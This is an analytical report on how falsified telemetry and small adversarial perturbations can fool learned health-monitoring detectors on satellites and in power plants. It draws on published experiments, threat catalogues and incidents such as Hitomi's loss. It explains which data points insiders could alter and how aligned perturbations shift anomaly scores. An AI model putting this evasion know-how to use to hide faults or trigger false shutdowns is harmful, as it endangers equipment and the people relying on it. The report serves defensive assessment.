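In the experiment, the on-board software identified a sender by the label and format of its messages, so it accepted a well-formed false message as the star tracker's own. Operators relied on a status field to check that the star tracker was working, but the part sending the false readings also supplied that field. The ground archive then stored those readings as ordinary mission history without recording which part had produced them, so an engineer who later trained a detector on the archive could not identify them by origin.

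Verifying the radio signal would not have helped, because the satellite sent the false readings over its genuine link. Such verification addresses attacks that bypass the satellite. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of one, in which researchers inserted false wildfire images into the data from an Earth-observation satellite.

The study covers one device in a simulator. It assumes an insider at a supplier who knows the satellite's interfaces in detail, and the team did not assess how common such access is. The team considers existing anomaly detectors unlikely to notice this kind of deception but did not test this, because the simulation did not include a learned detector. A detector that compares the star tracker's readings with those of the gyroscopes might well find a disagreement, and the team recommends checks of this kind.

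### What the spacecraft threat catalogues cover

The Aerospace Corporation catalogues attack techniques in SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis). The *SPARTA User Guide* describes these techniques as either theoretically possible or proven in laboratories, on-orbit exercises and hacking workshops. An entry is therefore a good reason to examine a mission's design, but not evidence that anyone has attacked a satellite that way.

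Three entries apply directly to health monitoring. The one on false sensor data includes temperatures, currents, voltages and pressures. According to the broader entry, which MITRE's *Spoofing* reproduces, the mistake is to assume that data are authentic once they pass "basic sanity checks".

The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022) covers contaminated training data, including the routine health telemetry that anomaly models learn from. The mission team trusts the resulting model because its own staff trained it, and sends it to the spacecraft as a routine update. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes contaminating the training data for a narrower purpose, so that security monitoring classifies an intruder's activity as normal.

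SPARTA gives each technique a notional risk score from 1 to 25, based on judgements of likelihood and impact. For a highly critical mission, false sensor data scores 21, training data altered to hide an intrusion scores 18, and the more general contamination entry scores 14. Only scores of 20 and above count as high. The scores are a starting point for a mission's own assessment and don't measure how often attacks occur. Their order is plausible because a false reading can mislead a limit alarm, a control loop or an engineer, whereas contaminated training data does harm only through a model that learns from it.

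Which threats matter also depends on the mission. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, separate models that predict from models that generate new data, and then consider six features of the mission:

- its purpose and operating conditions;
- its limits on power, memory and computing;
- how, where and when the model learns;
- where the spacecraft stores the model;
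- who can send commands and software to the spacecraft;
- who can inspect the model or observe its answers.

A health detector is one of the predictive models. If the team trains it on the ground and loads it before launch, someone could alter it without access to the spacecraft, so the ground computers need as much attention as the command link. A detector that learns on board adds entries to the table, because there are more points where someone could alter the data. A purchased product may contain a model whose training data the buyer has never seen. Thummala and colleagues also expect weaknesses to spread more easily between missions as more of them adopt the same open-source flight software.

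Their paper criticised SPARTA for treating contaminated training data only as a way to evade security monitoring. That criticism no longer holds, because SPARTA's current catalogue also covers models for guidance, image classification and general anomaly screening.

Thummala and colleagues ran two simulations with NASA flight software, neither of which involved a health monitor. In one, they raised the learning rate of a navigation model, which sets how far the model adjusts at each step of training, and retrained it. The model predicted changes in a vehicle's velocity from its other measurements. Its mean squared error rose from close to zero at the lowest learning rate to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

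The team changed a training setting, not the data, although the paper calls this data poisoning. The unaltered program also had enormous errors when the team chose a high learning rate, so the result mostly confirms that a bad setting ruins the model. Engineers who tested the new model on a few known readings would immediately notice the problem.

In the other simulation, the team added random noise to images from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. A classifier that had recognised craters in the clean images could no longer find them. The team showed example images but gave no detection rate. Both simulations show that a person who can write to a model or its input can make the model useless, but determining how well a small, inconspicuous change would hide a worn bearing requires measurements on health detectors themselves.

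### The path in a power plant

The next table traces the vibration reading from a feedwater pump. Its answers are also illustrative, except for the points about two-way database links and unknown supplier access, which reflect official US advice.

| Point | Who can write to it | Would anyone notice a change? | Does control or protection use the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor and cable | Technicians and anyone else who can reach the pump | Yes, if a technician checks with a hand-held meter | Only if high vibration stops the pump automatically |
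| Controller | Control engineers, outside contractors, anyone who can reach it over the network | Yes, if staff compare its program with a stored copy | Yes, for the readings it uses to run equipment |
| Plant database | Administrators and the programs that fill it, plus people on the office network if the link runs both ways | Yes, if someone compares it with the instrument | Usually not |
| Training archive | Data engineers, analysts, sometimes a supplier | Unlikely without a protected copy | No |
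| Model file and threshold | The developers, the supplier, whoever installs updates | Yes, if someone compares them with the approved version | No, unless an alarm stops the pump |
| Supplier's remote access | The supplier's staff and anyone with their passwords | Perhaps not, since the plant may not know the connection exists | Depends on which machines it reaches |

Power-plant data is much easier to check than satellite data because someone can walk to a pump with a meter. But a remote monitoring centre may have been set up to avoid such visits, so the check may not happen.

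The threat to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) has become more pressing. These industrial computers read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps and valves. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning issued in August by five US government agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), reports that unidentified attackers are looking for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers use scripts that they wrote with the help of AI and disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. AI greatly reduces the expertise and time this work requires.

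The agencies judge that the attackers probably want a lasting understanding of the facilities they target. Their purposes are to test and refine their methods against particular controller models, and to learn how a site works so that they can later change what its controllers do and disrupt its operations. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI summarises the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, without confirmed destructive attacks.

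Energy is one of the six sectors that the agencies list as most targeted, but they name no power plant and do not discuss learned anomaly detectors. The warning still affects a detector's threat model, because the targeted controllers may supply its readings. The targeted models also include Siemens's safety controllers. A plant that uses these for protection has to check whether someone who can tamper with normal control could also reach them, rather than assume that protection will still work.

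Stuxnet is the historical case of falsified monitoring data. Vanlyssel and colleagues recount how the malware showed operators at Iran's Natanz site normal readings while it damaged hundreds of centrifuges.

The agencies warn that owners who use outside contractors may not realise that remote access has left their controllers exposed. A plant therefore has to ask its suppliers for a list of connections rather than rely on its own records. For links to the plant database, the agencies recommend one-way gateways where appropriate. These let data leave the plant's control network but let nothing back in. A gateway protects the equipment from people on the office network, but those people may still be able to alter the copy of the data on their side. If the detector reads that copy, the gateway does not protect the detector.

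### Known attacks

A non-exhaustive search of public sources up to October 2026 found no confirmed attack on a learned health-monitoring model on a satellite or in a power plant. Vanlyssel and colleagues also know of no publicly confirmed case of a component in orbit sending false telemetry.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety. Few operators rely on learned detectors so far, and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that the record of past spacecraft incidents is limited. An operator who mistakes a falsified reading for a broken sensor will also not report an attack.

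Interference with monitoring data is a real problem in industry, but the closest cases involve conventional monitoring rather than a learned model. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* recalls an official warning from April 2026 about attackers with links to Iran who had targeted controllers from a manufacturer other than Siemens and in some cases had changed the data on operators' displays. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports attacks on automatic tank gauges, which could let an intruder turn off the monitoring of fuel levels, temperatures and leaks.

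### Whether an intruder has easier ways to do harm

Someone who can alter telemetry may be able to do much worse, so they may have little reason to fool the detector. Thummala and colleagues expect an attacker who can send commands to a spacecraft to corrupt or delete a model outright, since subtle deception takes more effort and achieves less. On a satellite without a learned detector, the same attacker could switch off the wheel.

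The objection is largely right about people who already control the equipment. A mission with poorly protected commands should secure them before spending money to defend its detector against subtle manipulation. But the objection assumes that the attacker wants immediate harm and doesn't mind being noticed.

Some attackers gain more from delay. According to The Aerospace Corporation, altered health data can lead operators to recognize a problem late or blame it on the environment. The wheel example shows how long a delay could be. Suppose the bearing runs at 2,000 rpm, where its normal temperature is 30 °C, and wear warms it by 0.5 °C a week. The detector raises an alarm at 3 °C above normal, after about six weeks. The limit alarm goes off at 50 °C, after about 40 weeks. Someone who disables only the detector therefore hides the wear for about 34 more weeks, while the team keeps using a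 wheel it might have saved.

The person who hides the wear may not have caused it. Bearings wear out in normal use, and a contractor whose payment depends on a pump's availability might want to hide the wear for a while without wanting to break anything.

Many people who cannot operate the equipment can still change the data, including database administrators, data analysts, the staff of a remote monitoring centre and the supplier that retrains the model. They cannot stop a feedwater pump directly. But if the detector's alarm can stop the pump, they can cause a shutdown by altering data to trigger a false alarm, which gives them control they were never authorised to have.

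In its advice on fault management, the Aerospace Corporation asks designers to consider, for every automatic response, whether someone could trigger it on purpose and would benefit from the result.

An operator with limited time should therefore start with the points where people who cannot command the equipment could alter data unnoticed. In both tables, these are likely to be the training archive and the model file. In a plant, they are also likely to include any copy of the database outside the control network. Checking these points becomes urgent if the detector has replaced a test, because a suppressed alarm can then hide a fault for much longer.

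## What altered sensor data does to a detector

Someone who can write to a telemetry archive can hide a hot bearing by replacing a reading of 38 °C with 31 °C. An engineer who looks at the graph may notice a change that large, so researchers have asked whether changes too small to see can also mislead a detector. Such changes can mislead several neural networks, but the published experiments mainly show detectors raising many false alarms. There is much less evidence that small changes can hide a fault, and one set of experiments suggests that in some conditions they cannot.

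### How small changes add up

A detector that reads 30 channels over 50 moments in time has 30 × 50 = 1,500 inputs. Suppose its anomaly score is a simple weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅₀₀x₁₅₀₀.

Each x is a reading's distance from its average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much a quantity varies), and every weight w is 0.01. In this example, someone shifts every reading by 0.1 standard deviations, which is about half a degree for a temperature with a standard deviation of about 5 °C.

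One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If all 1,500 changes push the score in the same direction, it moves by 1,500 × 0.001 = 1.5. If their directions are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by √1,500 × 0.001, or about 0.04. The aligned changes have almost 40 times the effect, even though each reading changes by the same amount in both cases.

A shift of 1.5 is almost four times the score's standard deviation, which is about 0.39 if the readings are independent. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal data would then be about 0.9. Random changes leave the false-positive rate at about 1%, but aligned changes raise it to 94%. A detector that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may therefore still fail when someone chooses the changes.

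Aligned changes have a larger effect than random ones, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With two inputs, the factor is only 1.4. Reading many channels over a long period gives a detector more information about faults, but it also gives an attacker more inputs to alter.

The attacker does not need to know the exact weights. An attacker who guesses the right direction for three-quarters of the inputs and the wrong one for the rest still moves the score by 0.75, half the maximum. Keeping the model secret therefore gives only partial protection.

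### Where real detectors differ from this picture

Most detectors calculate the expected value from the same altered readings that they then score. What happens next depends on the type of model.

PCA measures how far the readings lie from a line or plane of normal behaviour, and moving a point cannot change that distance by more than the point moved. So if no reading changes by more than 0.1, the typical error per reading (its root mean square) cannot change by more than 0.1 either. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance the most that a given alteration could move the score.

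In a small detector like the reaction wheel's, small changes to the sensor data can change the result only for readings already close to the threshold. Suppose the bearing temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and the speed has one of 1,000 rpm. Changes of 0.1 standard deviations are then 0.5 °C and 100 rpm, and together they can move the score by at most 1 °C. The hot bearing's score drops from 8 °C to 7 °C, still far above the threshold of 3 °C. But a normal reading's score could rise from 2.5 °C to 3.5 °C and cause a false alarm.

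A neural network has no such guaranteed limit. Many slight changes may make its forecast far off, because ordinary training does not prevent this. Its response also varies with the state of the equipment, so its effective weights differ between full power and start-up.

Other features of real systems make an attacker's task harder. Channels depend on one another, so a change that breaks a physical relation can look abnormal. Many detectors use each reading in several overlapping windows, so an alteration that lowers one score may raise the next. Most importantly, the calculation with 1,500 inputs assumes that the attacker can alter all of them, which might be possible for a database administrator but not for a technician who has tampered with one sensor.

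Altered sensor data should cause false alarms more easily than it hides faults. A healthy machine's readings lie close to their expected values, so almost any disturbance increases the error between the two. To hide a fault, the changes have to cancel the particular error it causes without creating others.

### Three detectors with altered data

*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on satellite telemetry, which tested three detectors that were then among the strongest published. MSCRED reconstructs stretches of data from many channels. CLMPPCA forecasts the next readings and compares the forecast error with a threshold based on a moving average. MTAD-GAT forecasts and reconstructs data, using a network that learns which channels influence each other.

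The team tested MSCRED on a synthetic data set with 30 channels. The team tested MTAD-GAT on computer server data and on telemetry from the Mars Science Laboratory rover and SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture. CLMPPCA came from the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI), which used it for the Earth-observation satellite KOMPSAT-5. The team obtained private telemetry from that satellite.

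In the main experiments, an attacker could change a reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The team chose the changes with two standard methods from image recognition, one weaker and one stronger. It considered both an attacker who knew the model completely and one who had no access to it and worked out the changes on a simpler model of a similar kind.

For MSCRED and MTAD-GAT the team reported F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for the detection rate:

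F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is 1 for a perfect detector. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the weaker method, then the stronger.

| Detector and data | F1, unaltered | F1, attacker knows the model | F1, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic | 0.890 | 0.493 / 0.492 | 0.671 / 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 / 0.687 | 0.751 / 0.727 |
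| MTAD-GAT, SMAP satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 / 0.775 | 0.847 / 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 0.999 | 0.803 / 0.665 | 0.852 / 0.749 |

All the scores fell, including those for the attacker without access. That attacker still needs similar data to build a substitute model, which Tariq and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to get. Someone who can read the training archive could get that data there, so an operator who lists who can write to the archive should also list who can read it.

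The size of the effect varied a lot. On the SMAP data, F1 fell by only 0.12 even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The abstract mentions performance as low as 0%, but no F1 score reported for the three detectors is below 0.49.

Another test on MSCRED limited the total size of all the changes together instead of the size of each one. Three of the four methods then had almost no effect, while the fourth again made the detector flag everything. Tariq and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of finding good changes under such a limit. The weighted sum suggests a simpler reason, because the score can move by at most 0.04 if the combined change across 1,500 inputs is limited to a distance of 0.1. A claim that a detector is robust to small changes therefore needs to define "small".

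### The errors on KOMPSAT-5

For KOMPSAT-5, the team reported prediction errors for ten subsystems, each with its own model. The table uses the stronger method. The ratios are calculated from the reported errors.

| Subsystem | Error, unaltered | Error, attacker knows the model | Ratio | Ratio, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.688 | 28 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.748 | 37 | 19 |
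| 3 | 0.646 | 11.20 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.205 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 2.459 | 32 | 17 |
| 6 | 0.081 | 3.391 | 42 | 20 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.430 | 15 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.231 | 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.043 | 1.798 | 42 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.555 | 5 | 2 |

The paper's text describes an increase in error of up to twentyfold, but its figures show larger increases in five of the ten subsystems, with a maximum of about 42-fold. In subsystem 10 the error rose only fivefold, so vulnerability differed widely between parts of the same satellite.

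The model also seems to have amplified the changes. Moving a reading by 0.1 can directly add at most 0.1 to its absolute error. If the reported errors are averages in the same standardised units, all ten rose by more than 0.1, and subsystem 6's rose by 3.3. The rest of the increase must have come from the forecasts, which became less accurate when many inputs moved slightly. A PCA detector could not have amplified the changes in this way.

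The increase in error was typically about half as large when the attacker had no access to the model. In the weighted sum, a person who guesses three-quarters of the directions correctly also achieves half the full effect. This comparison makes the result unsurprising, though it doesn't show that the substitute models gave the right direction for three-quarters of the inputs. Models trained on similar data learn similar relations, so changes that mislead one will often mislead another.

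According to Tariq and colleagues, the prediction error on the altered data was always above the threshold, so the detector raised an alarm constantly, whether or not the satellite had a fault.

### False alarms or hidden faults

A detector that flags everything misses no faults, but its alarms are useless. Raising the threshold may not help. On the altered synthetic data, MSCRED's scores were higher throughout and followed much the same pattern as during normal periods, so the real anomalies no longer stood out.

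This is different from hiding a fault so that the display shows nothing wrong. Tariq and colleagues list both as goals of an attacker, but they search for changes that increase a model's error. If a detector uses that error as its score, such changes produce alarms. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how hard it would be to hide a fault with changes of the same size.

The F1 scores also do not show whether the detector raised false alarms or missed anomalies. MTAD-GAT's 0.687 on the rover data could equally mean that it still found every abnormal reading but wrongly flagged about 10% of the normal ones, or that it raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the abnormal readings. The paper is inconsistent about which happened. Its main text reports many false alarms for the rover, but an appendix reports fewer alarms and more missed anomalies. For the server data, the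 same appendix reports many false alarms.

Some of the scores also don't match the description of what happened. Only 1.1% of the synthetic data is abnormal, so a detector that flags all of it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. But for the stronger method, the paper reports a recall of 0.500, a precision of 0.485 and an F1 of 0.492.

The published figures may be averages of the results for normal and abnormal data. But a detector that flagged nothing would get similar averages, and the plotted anomaly scores stay above the threshold, which supports the claim that MSCRED flagged everything. The F1 of 0.50 reported for all the KOMPSAT-5 subsystems raises the same problem, since only 1% of that data set is abnormal. The plots and prediction errors are therefore better evidence than the F1 scores.

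An F1 of 0.950 on unaltered data does not prove that a detector was good at finding faults. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods. It also showed that a common score adjustment, which can count a whole abnormal stretch as found after a single alarm, can produce misleading rankings.

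The published results include no comparison with random changes of the same size. That comparison would show whether the detectors are vulnerable only to carefully chosen changes or also to a slight increase in sensor noise. An operator would have to worry about vulnerability to noise even if nobody attacked the system.

The evidence for power plants is weaker than the paper suggests. Tariq and colleagues write that they degraded systems deployed in the power-plant and aerospace industries, but their anomaly-detection results include no power-plant measurements. The developers of the MSCRED detector had tested it on power-plant data that were not public, so Tariq's team used the synthetic dataset from the same work. The experiment supports a concern about detectors of this kind, but it does not measure how one would behave on power-plant equipment such as a feedwater pump.

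### What followed at the Korean operator

The KOMPSAT-5 case is unusual because it involved a detector in use. Tariq and colleagues reported the weakness to CLMPPCA's developers, who reproduced it on the deployed system. When the paper appeared, the system was offline and KARI's developers were looking for defences. The reproduction was not fully independent, because Tariq and Woo were among CLMPPCA's authors. Even so, a test on the deployed system is stronger evidence than one on a laboratory copy.

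Public sources up to October 2026 do not show whether CLMPPCA returned to service. Work at the institute continued, and Lee and Woo (2024) report in *Saliency-Aware Time Series Anomaly Detection for Space Applications* that a new detector, SalAD, is deployed on the satellites "K3A and K5", presumably KOMPSAT-3A and KOMPSAT-5. They evaluated it on six orbital elements, the numbers that describe a satellite's path, and on four benchmark data sets. Because SalAD was tested on orbits rather than temperatures and currents, it may not do the same job as CLMPPCA.

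Lee and Woo's summary of their tests does not mention manipulated data, so the new deployment does not show that the institute solved the problem. Also in 2024, KARI's Hyojung Ahn presented *A Study on AI-based system anomaly detection and monitoring method*, which uses data from South Korea's lunar orbiter. The institute evidently kept pursuing machine learning for spacecraft monitoring after the finding.

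### When physics limits an attacker

Experiments on a water-treatment test bed gave a much more reassuring result. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) tested whether an attacker could evade a detector and still cause physical harm. They used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down but working water-treatment plant in Singapore. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks, and the researchers selected 18 that relied on false sensor readings.

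The attacker in this study knew everything about the detector but could change only sensor readings, and the same false readings went to both the plant's controller and the detector. The readings therefore had to be wrong enough to make the controller act harmfully, yet close enough to the detector's forecast to keep the anomaly score below the threshold.

In one case, a false water level would have caused a tank to run too low. The team found altered readings that kept the false level and raised no alarm when the detector modelled only that level sensor. When the detector also modelled one other measurement, the same search still produced readings that escaped detection, but they no longer contained the false level and so would not have caused the controller to let the tank run low.

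The team saw the same behaviour with autoencoders. For some of the other attacks, they could not evade even a one-sensor detector without losing the intended effect. When they limited the changes to 0.05 in the model's units, every attempt failed. Kravchik and Shabtai attribute this to the laws of physics, the continuity of signals and the controller's logic. For example, a water level cannot change instantly, and opening a valve has to change the flow.

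This result is compatible with the one from KOMPSAT-5. Tariq and colleagues pushed the score of mostly normal data above the threshold, which needs no physical effect, while Kravchik and Shabtai tried to keep the score of harmful data below it. An operator can reasonably worry about the false alarms and still take some reassurance from the water-treatment result.

That reassurance is limited because the team had only recordings, so it inferred the physical effects and never ran the altered readings through the plant, which might have reacted differently. Its detectors had not been trained on data from a plant under attack. The 18 attacks were not designed to be hard to detect, and failing to find a successful alteration does not prove that none exists. Kravchik and Shabtai also cite earlier work in which altered readings brought a chemical reactor to a dangerous pressure without alerting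 the detectors.

They acknowledge the need for tests on a real system, but also write that the finding lets operators trust the detector's decisions, which goes further than the experiments justify. The abstract of the journal version, *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), also includes the claim that an attacker must give up the physical effect to evade detection.

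### How far the physical limit applies to health monitoring

The limit depends on the controller and the detector receiving the same false reading. In equipment-health monitoring, they often don't. A plant's detector usually reads from a database, and a satellite's ground-based detector reads telemetry after the on-board controller has used it. Someone can therefore alter the detector's copy without affecting the controller.

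Attackers may not need to cause a physical effect either. If the reaction wheel's bearing is already wearing out, they only have to hide the wear. They then no longer face the conflict that protected the water-treatment plant, but they still have to keep the altered readings consistent with one another.

Checking related channels against each other still helps. Suppose the detector reads the wheel's speed, bearing temperature and motor current, and the worn bearing raises both the temperature and the current. An attacker who lowers the reported temperature to 31 °C must also change the current to fit the speed, or the unusual current stays visible. Each physically related channel adds work for the attacker, but someone who can write to the whole database may be able to change all of them.

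A second data set in Kravchik and Shabtai's study came from a simulated water network in which attackers concealed seven attacks by replacing current readings with earlier normal ones. The detectors found all seven because the attackers left some related readings unchanged, and the replaced readings were physically inconsistent with them. At least one valve's status, for example, still showed its true value, although the data set's creators had reported that it was concealed too.

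Related measurements protect a detector best when they reach it by separate routes. If motor current and temperature readings come from the same database, checking one against the other will help against a tampered sensor but not against a dishonest database administrator, who could alter both.

The limit applies more directly when an attacker falsifies data on board, before the satellite's own control software reads it. To make the satellite point the wrong way, the attacker would have to change the reported orientation by a meaningful amount, which a detector could detect. This is only an argument by analogy, since Kravchik and Shabtai tested no satellite data. The false star-tracker readings in the simulation by Vanlyssel and colleagues would be a good test case.

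These physical constraints don't prevent false alarms. An attacker who wants to discredit a detector can send it physically impossible readings, which it will correctly flag. If an alarm can stop a reaction wheel or trip a pump, the attacker can cause that to happen without having to evade the detector.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has done little to resolve the difference between the two findings. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the robustness of machine learning in space remains mostly unexamined, and rates fault detection from telemetry as especially vulnerable. Shigol and colleagues based this rating on expert judgement and attack results from earlier research, not on tests of a health detector. They also note that operators currently use such models as advisory tools, which limits the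 immediate harm.

ESA has funded work on a related danger, hidden triggers in spacecraft forecasting models. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition to find them.

Reactor researchers have mostly studied whether a detector can recognise falsified data. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), from Purdue University, presents a method for identifying signals that have been replaced with earlier recordings. Its networks learn only from normal operation, and the team tested the method on real data from the university's PUR-1 research reactor. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) cites a detector that flagged cyberattacks on a simulated nuclear plant before the protection system acted.

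These results are encouraging, but the tests addressed a different question from the KOMPSAT-5 experiment. A detector may recognise a replayed signal that was not designed to evade it and still fail when someone alters the data to exploit the detector's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) makes this distinction about his own tests on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility. His disturbances represent an attacker's actions, but he did not optimise them against any detector.

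A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that optimised small changes against a detector on satellite or reactor data. It is therefore unclear whether current detectors withstand such changes better than the models from 2019 and 2020 that Tariq and colleagues tested. They may, for instance because some developers train detectors on altered examples, but an operator cannot assume this without measuring it on the equipment in question.

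## How the failures look to an operator and what to do

An operator on shift sees a display with no alarms, too many alarms, or an alarm that makes no sense. Each of these can have several causes, such as a stuck sensor, a tampered archive or an outdated model, and the operator cannot tell from the display which one is responsible. The first step is therefore to find a measurement that does not depend on the detector.

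| Failure | First visible signs | Likely wrong reaction | First independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault raises no alarm | Something outside the detector's inputs looks odd: lower solar power, a noise from the pump | Trust the quiet display and blame the odd reading | Measure the equipment with an instrument the detector does not use |
| False alarms flood in | Dozens of alarms within minutes, often from unrelated machines | Silence them all or raise the threshold | Check the limit alarms, then take one direct measurement on the most critical machine |
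| Monitoring stops without notice | Values or clocks on the screen stand still, computers respond slowly, no alarm has come for unusually long | Enjoy a quiet shift | Compare the time of the last reading with a clock |
| A false reading triggers a harmful response | Equipment stops or switches over for no physical reason | Assume that everything that follows is false too | Read a second sensor for the quantity that is now at risk |
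| Nobody believes an alarm | The same alarm keeps returning and staff close it without looking | Close it again | Inspect the machine once, or compare a reading from another source |

Mostly official accounts of real incidents show these failures in practice. None involved an attack on a learned detector, and only one is known to have involved malicious software. The incidents are evidence of how people and equipment behave when monitoring goes wrong, whatever the cause.

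### When monitoring goes quiet

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread from Ohio across eight US states and into Canada. The program that showed and sounded alarms for the Ohio utility FirstEnergy's part of the grid had failed. IT World Canada quotes the interim finding of the US-Canadian investigation that the alarm failure "may have contributed significantly" to the outage. The investigators found no evidence of sabotage.

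While trees short-circuited three of FirstEnergy's high-capacity lines, the company's staff did not know that their line-monitoring software had stopped working, according to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. The final report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, concluded that the utility "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider outage by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the software error was in a program compiled from four million lines of code.

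NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American body for grid reliability, blames the blackout on decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines. It explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) called the blackout preventable in the letter that accompanied its final report. The alarms' silent failure took away one chance to notice the problem. This happened in a grid control room, but an anomaly detector in a power plant can also stop without warning.

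One remedy is a test alarm that the system raises at a fixed interval, say every hour, so that staff can notice a failure when the alarm doesn't appear. The test has to start at the sensor end of the data path, because a test alarm that starts inside the display software will keep appearing after the data have stopped.

A frozen screen is harder to spot than a blank one because someone has to notice that nothing on it is changing. At 7:14 p.m. on 7 March 2008, a control-room operator at Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, noticed that displays in the control and computer rooms had stopped updating. According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), staff restarted the displays and the computers behind them, but this did not help. The plant's data link to the regulator was down for more than half an hour. The reactor stayed at full power throughout.

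The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its displays more gradually. On 25 January 2003 a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, flooded the site network with traffic. Computers became slow in the morning, a warning sign several hours before the displays failed. At 4:50 p.m. staff lost the safety parameter display, which gathers the plant's most important readings on one screen, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m. they also lost the plant process computer, for just over six hours (NRC information notice, 2003).

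The notice describes the operators as "burdened" but rates the event as not significant because the worm did not affect control or protection. An analogue backup to the safety display kept working, according to a news report archived by Information Security News. CBS News reports that operators used the two lost systems to track pressure and temperature during accidents, although neither was formally classified as safety equipment.

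The event shows why a plant needs a display that shares no network with its main computers. It does not show how a crew would have coped at full power or during an accident, because the plant had been shut down since February 2002. The worm came in through a consultant's data line that bypassed the company firewall. The company's IT staff had dealt with an NRC order about such connections a year earlier but had not told the engineers who looked after the plant computers.

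### A correct reading that the software rejected

The loss of the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi combined three of the failures in the table: a fault that raised no alarm, a correct measurement that the system rejected, and a harmful automatic response. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the space agency that operated the satellite, reconstructs the events from telemetry and simulations.

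Hitomi calculated its orientation from gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and star trackers. Gyroscopes have a small error that builds up over time, so the software estimated it by comparing their readings with those of a star tracker. After a planned turn on 26 March 2016, the estimate rose temporarily, as it had after earlier turns. This time the star tracker probably dropped out before the estimate could settle, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. It used the reaction wheels to counter this rotation, which made the satellite start turning, at less than the speed of a clock's hour hand.

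The star tracker then resumed work and measured the true orientation. But its measurement already differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree, and the software had a rule to reject star-tracker data beyond that limit. The rule was meant to keep occasional star-tracker noise from disturbing observations. In this case it excluded the only correct measurement in use. Operators of anomaly detectors should be wary of software that treats every disagreement as a sensor fault, because it can discard the one sensor that is right.

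A sun sensor could have exposed the error, but the on-board check for a wrong Sun direction used the same mistaken estimate. The designers had left the sensor out of this check because it was accurate only within a 20-degree range and normal observing needed 30, so including it might have sent the satellite into safe mode unnecessarily.

Ground stations had three contacts with Hitomi after the rotation began at about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time:

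| Contact | Turned since 4:10, at 21.7° an hour | What the telemetry showed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:49 | about 36° | Wrong orientation, low power, unusual temperatures |
| 7:31 | about 73° | Wrong orientation, unusual temperatures; satellite on the night side |
| 9:52 | about 124° | Wrong orientation, low power in daylight, wheels near their limit |

The angles are calculated from the rate, and the last agrees with JAXA's figure of about 123 degrees between the solar panels' proper direction and the Sun. Much of the telemetry looked healthy because communications and data handling were normal each time. JAXA had planned for ground staff, rather than the satellite, to watch a count of rejected star-tracker updates, but had not communicated the procedure well enough. Ground staff took no special action.

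Soon after the third contact, the wheels reached their limit and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Four weeks earlier, an operator had sent it new thruster settings. The operator did not know that some negative numbers should have been entered as positive ones, and nobody ran the settings through the simulator. The thrusters most likely made the satellite spin faster until the solar panels and other parts broke off at about 10:37 a.m.

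Several of these steps are JAXA's estimates, because the satellite was out of contact for much of the time. The wrong settings and the three sets of abnormal telemetry are better established, because JAXA had records of both. Operators can learn from these records that low solar power was an independent sign of wrong pointing more than four hours before the thrusters fired, and that a safe mode with untested settings may be more dangerous than the fault that triggers it.

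### When missing data cause a real hazard

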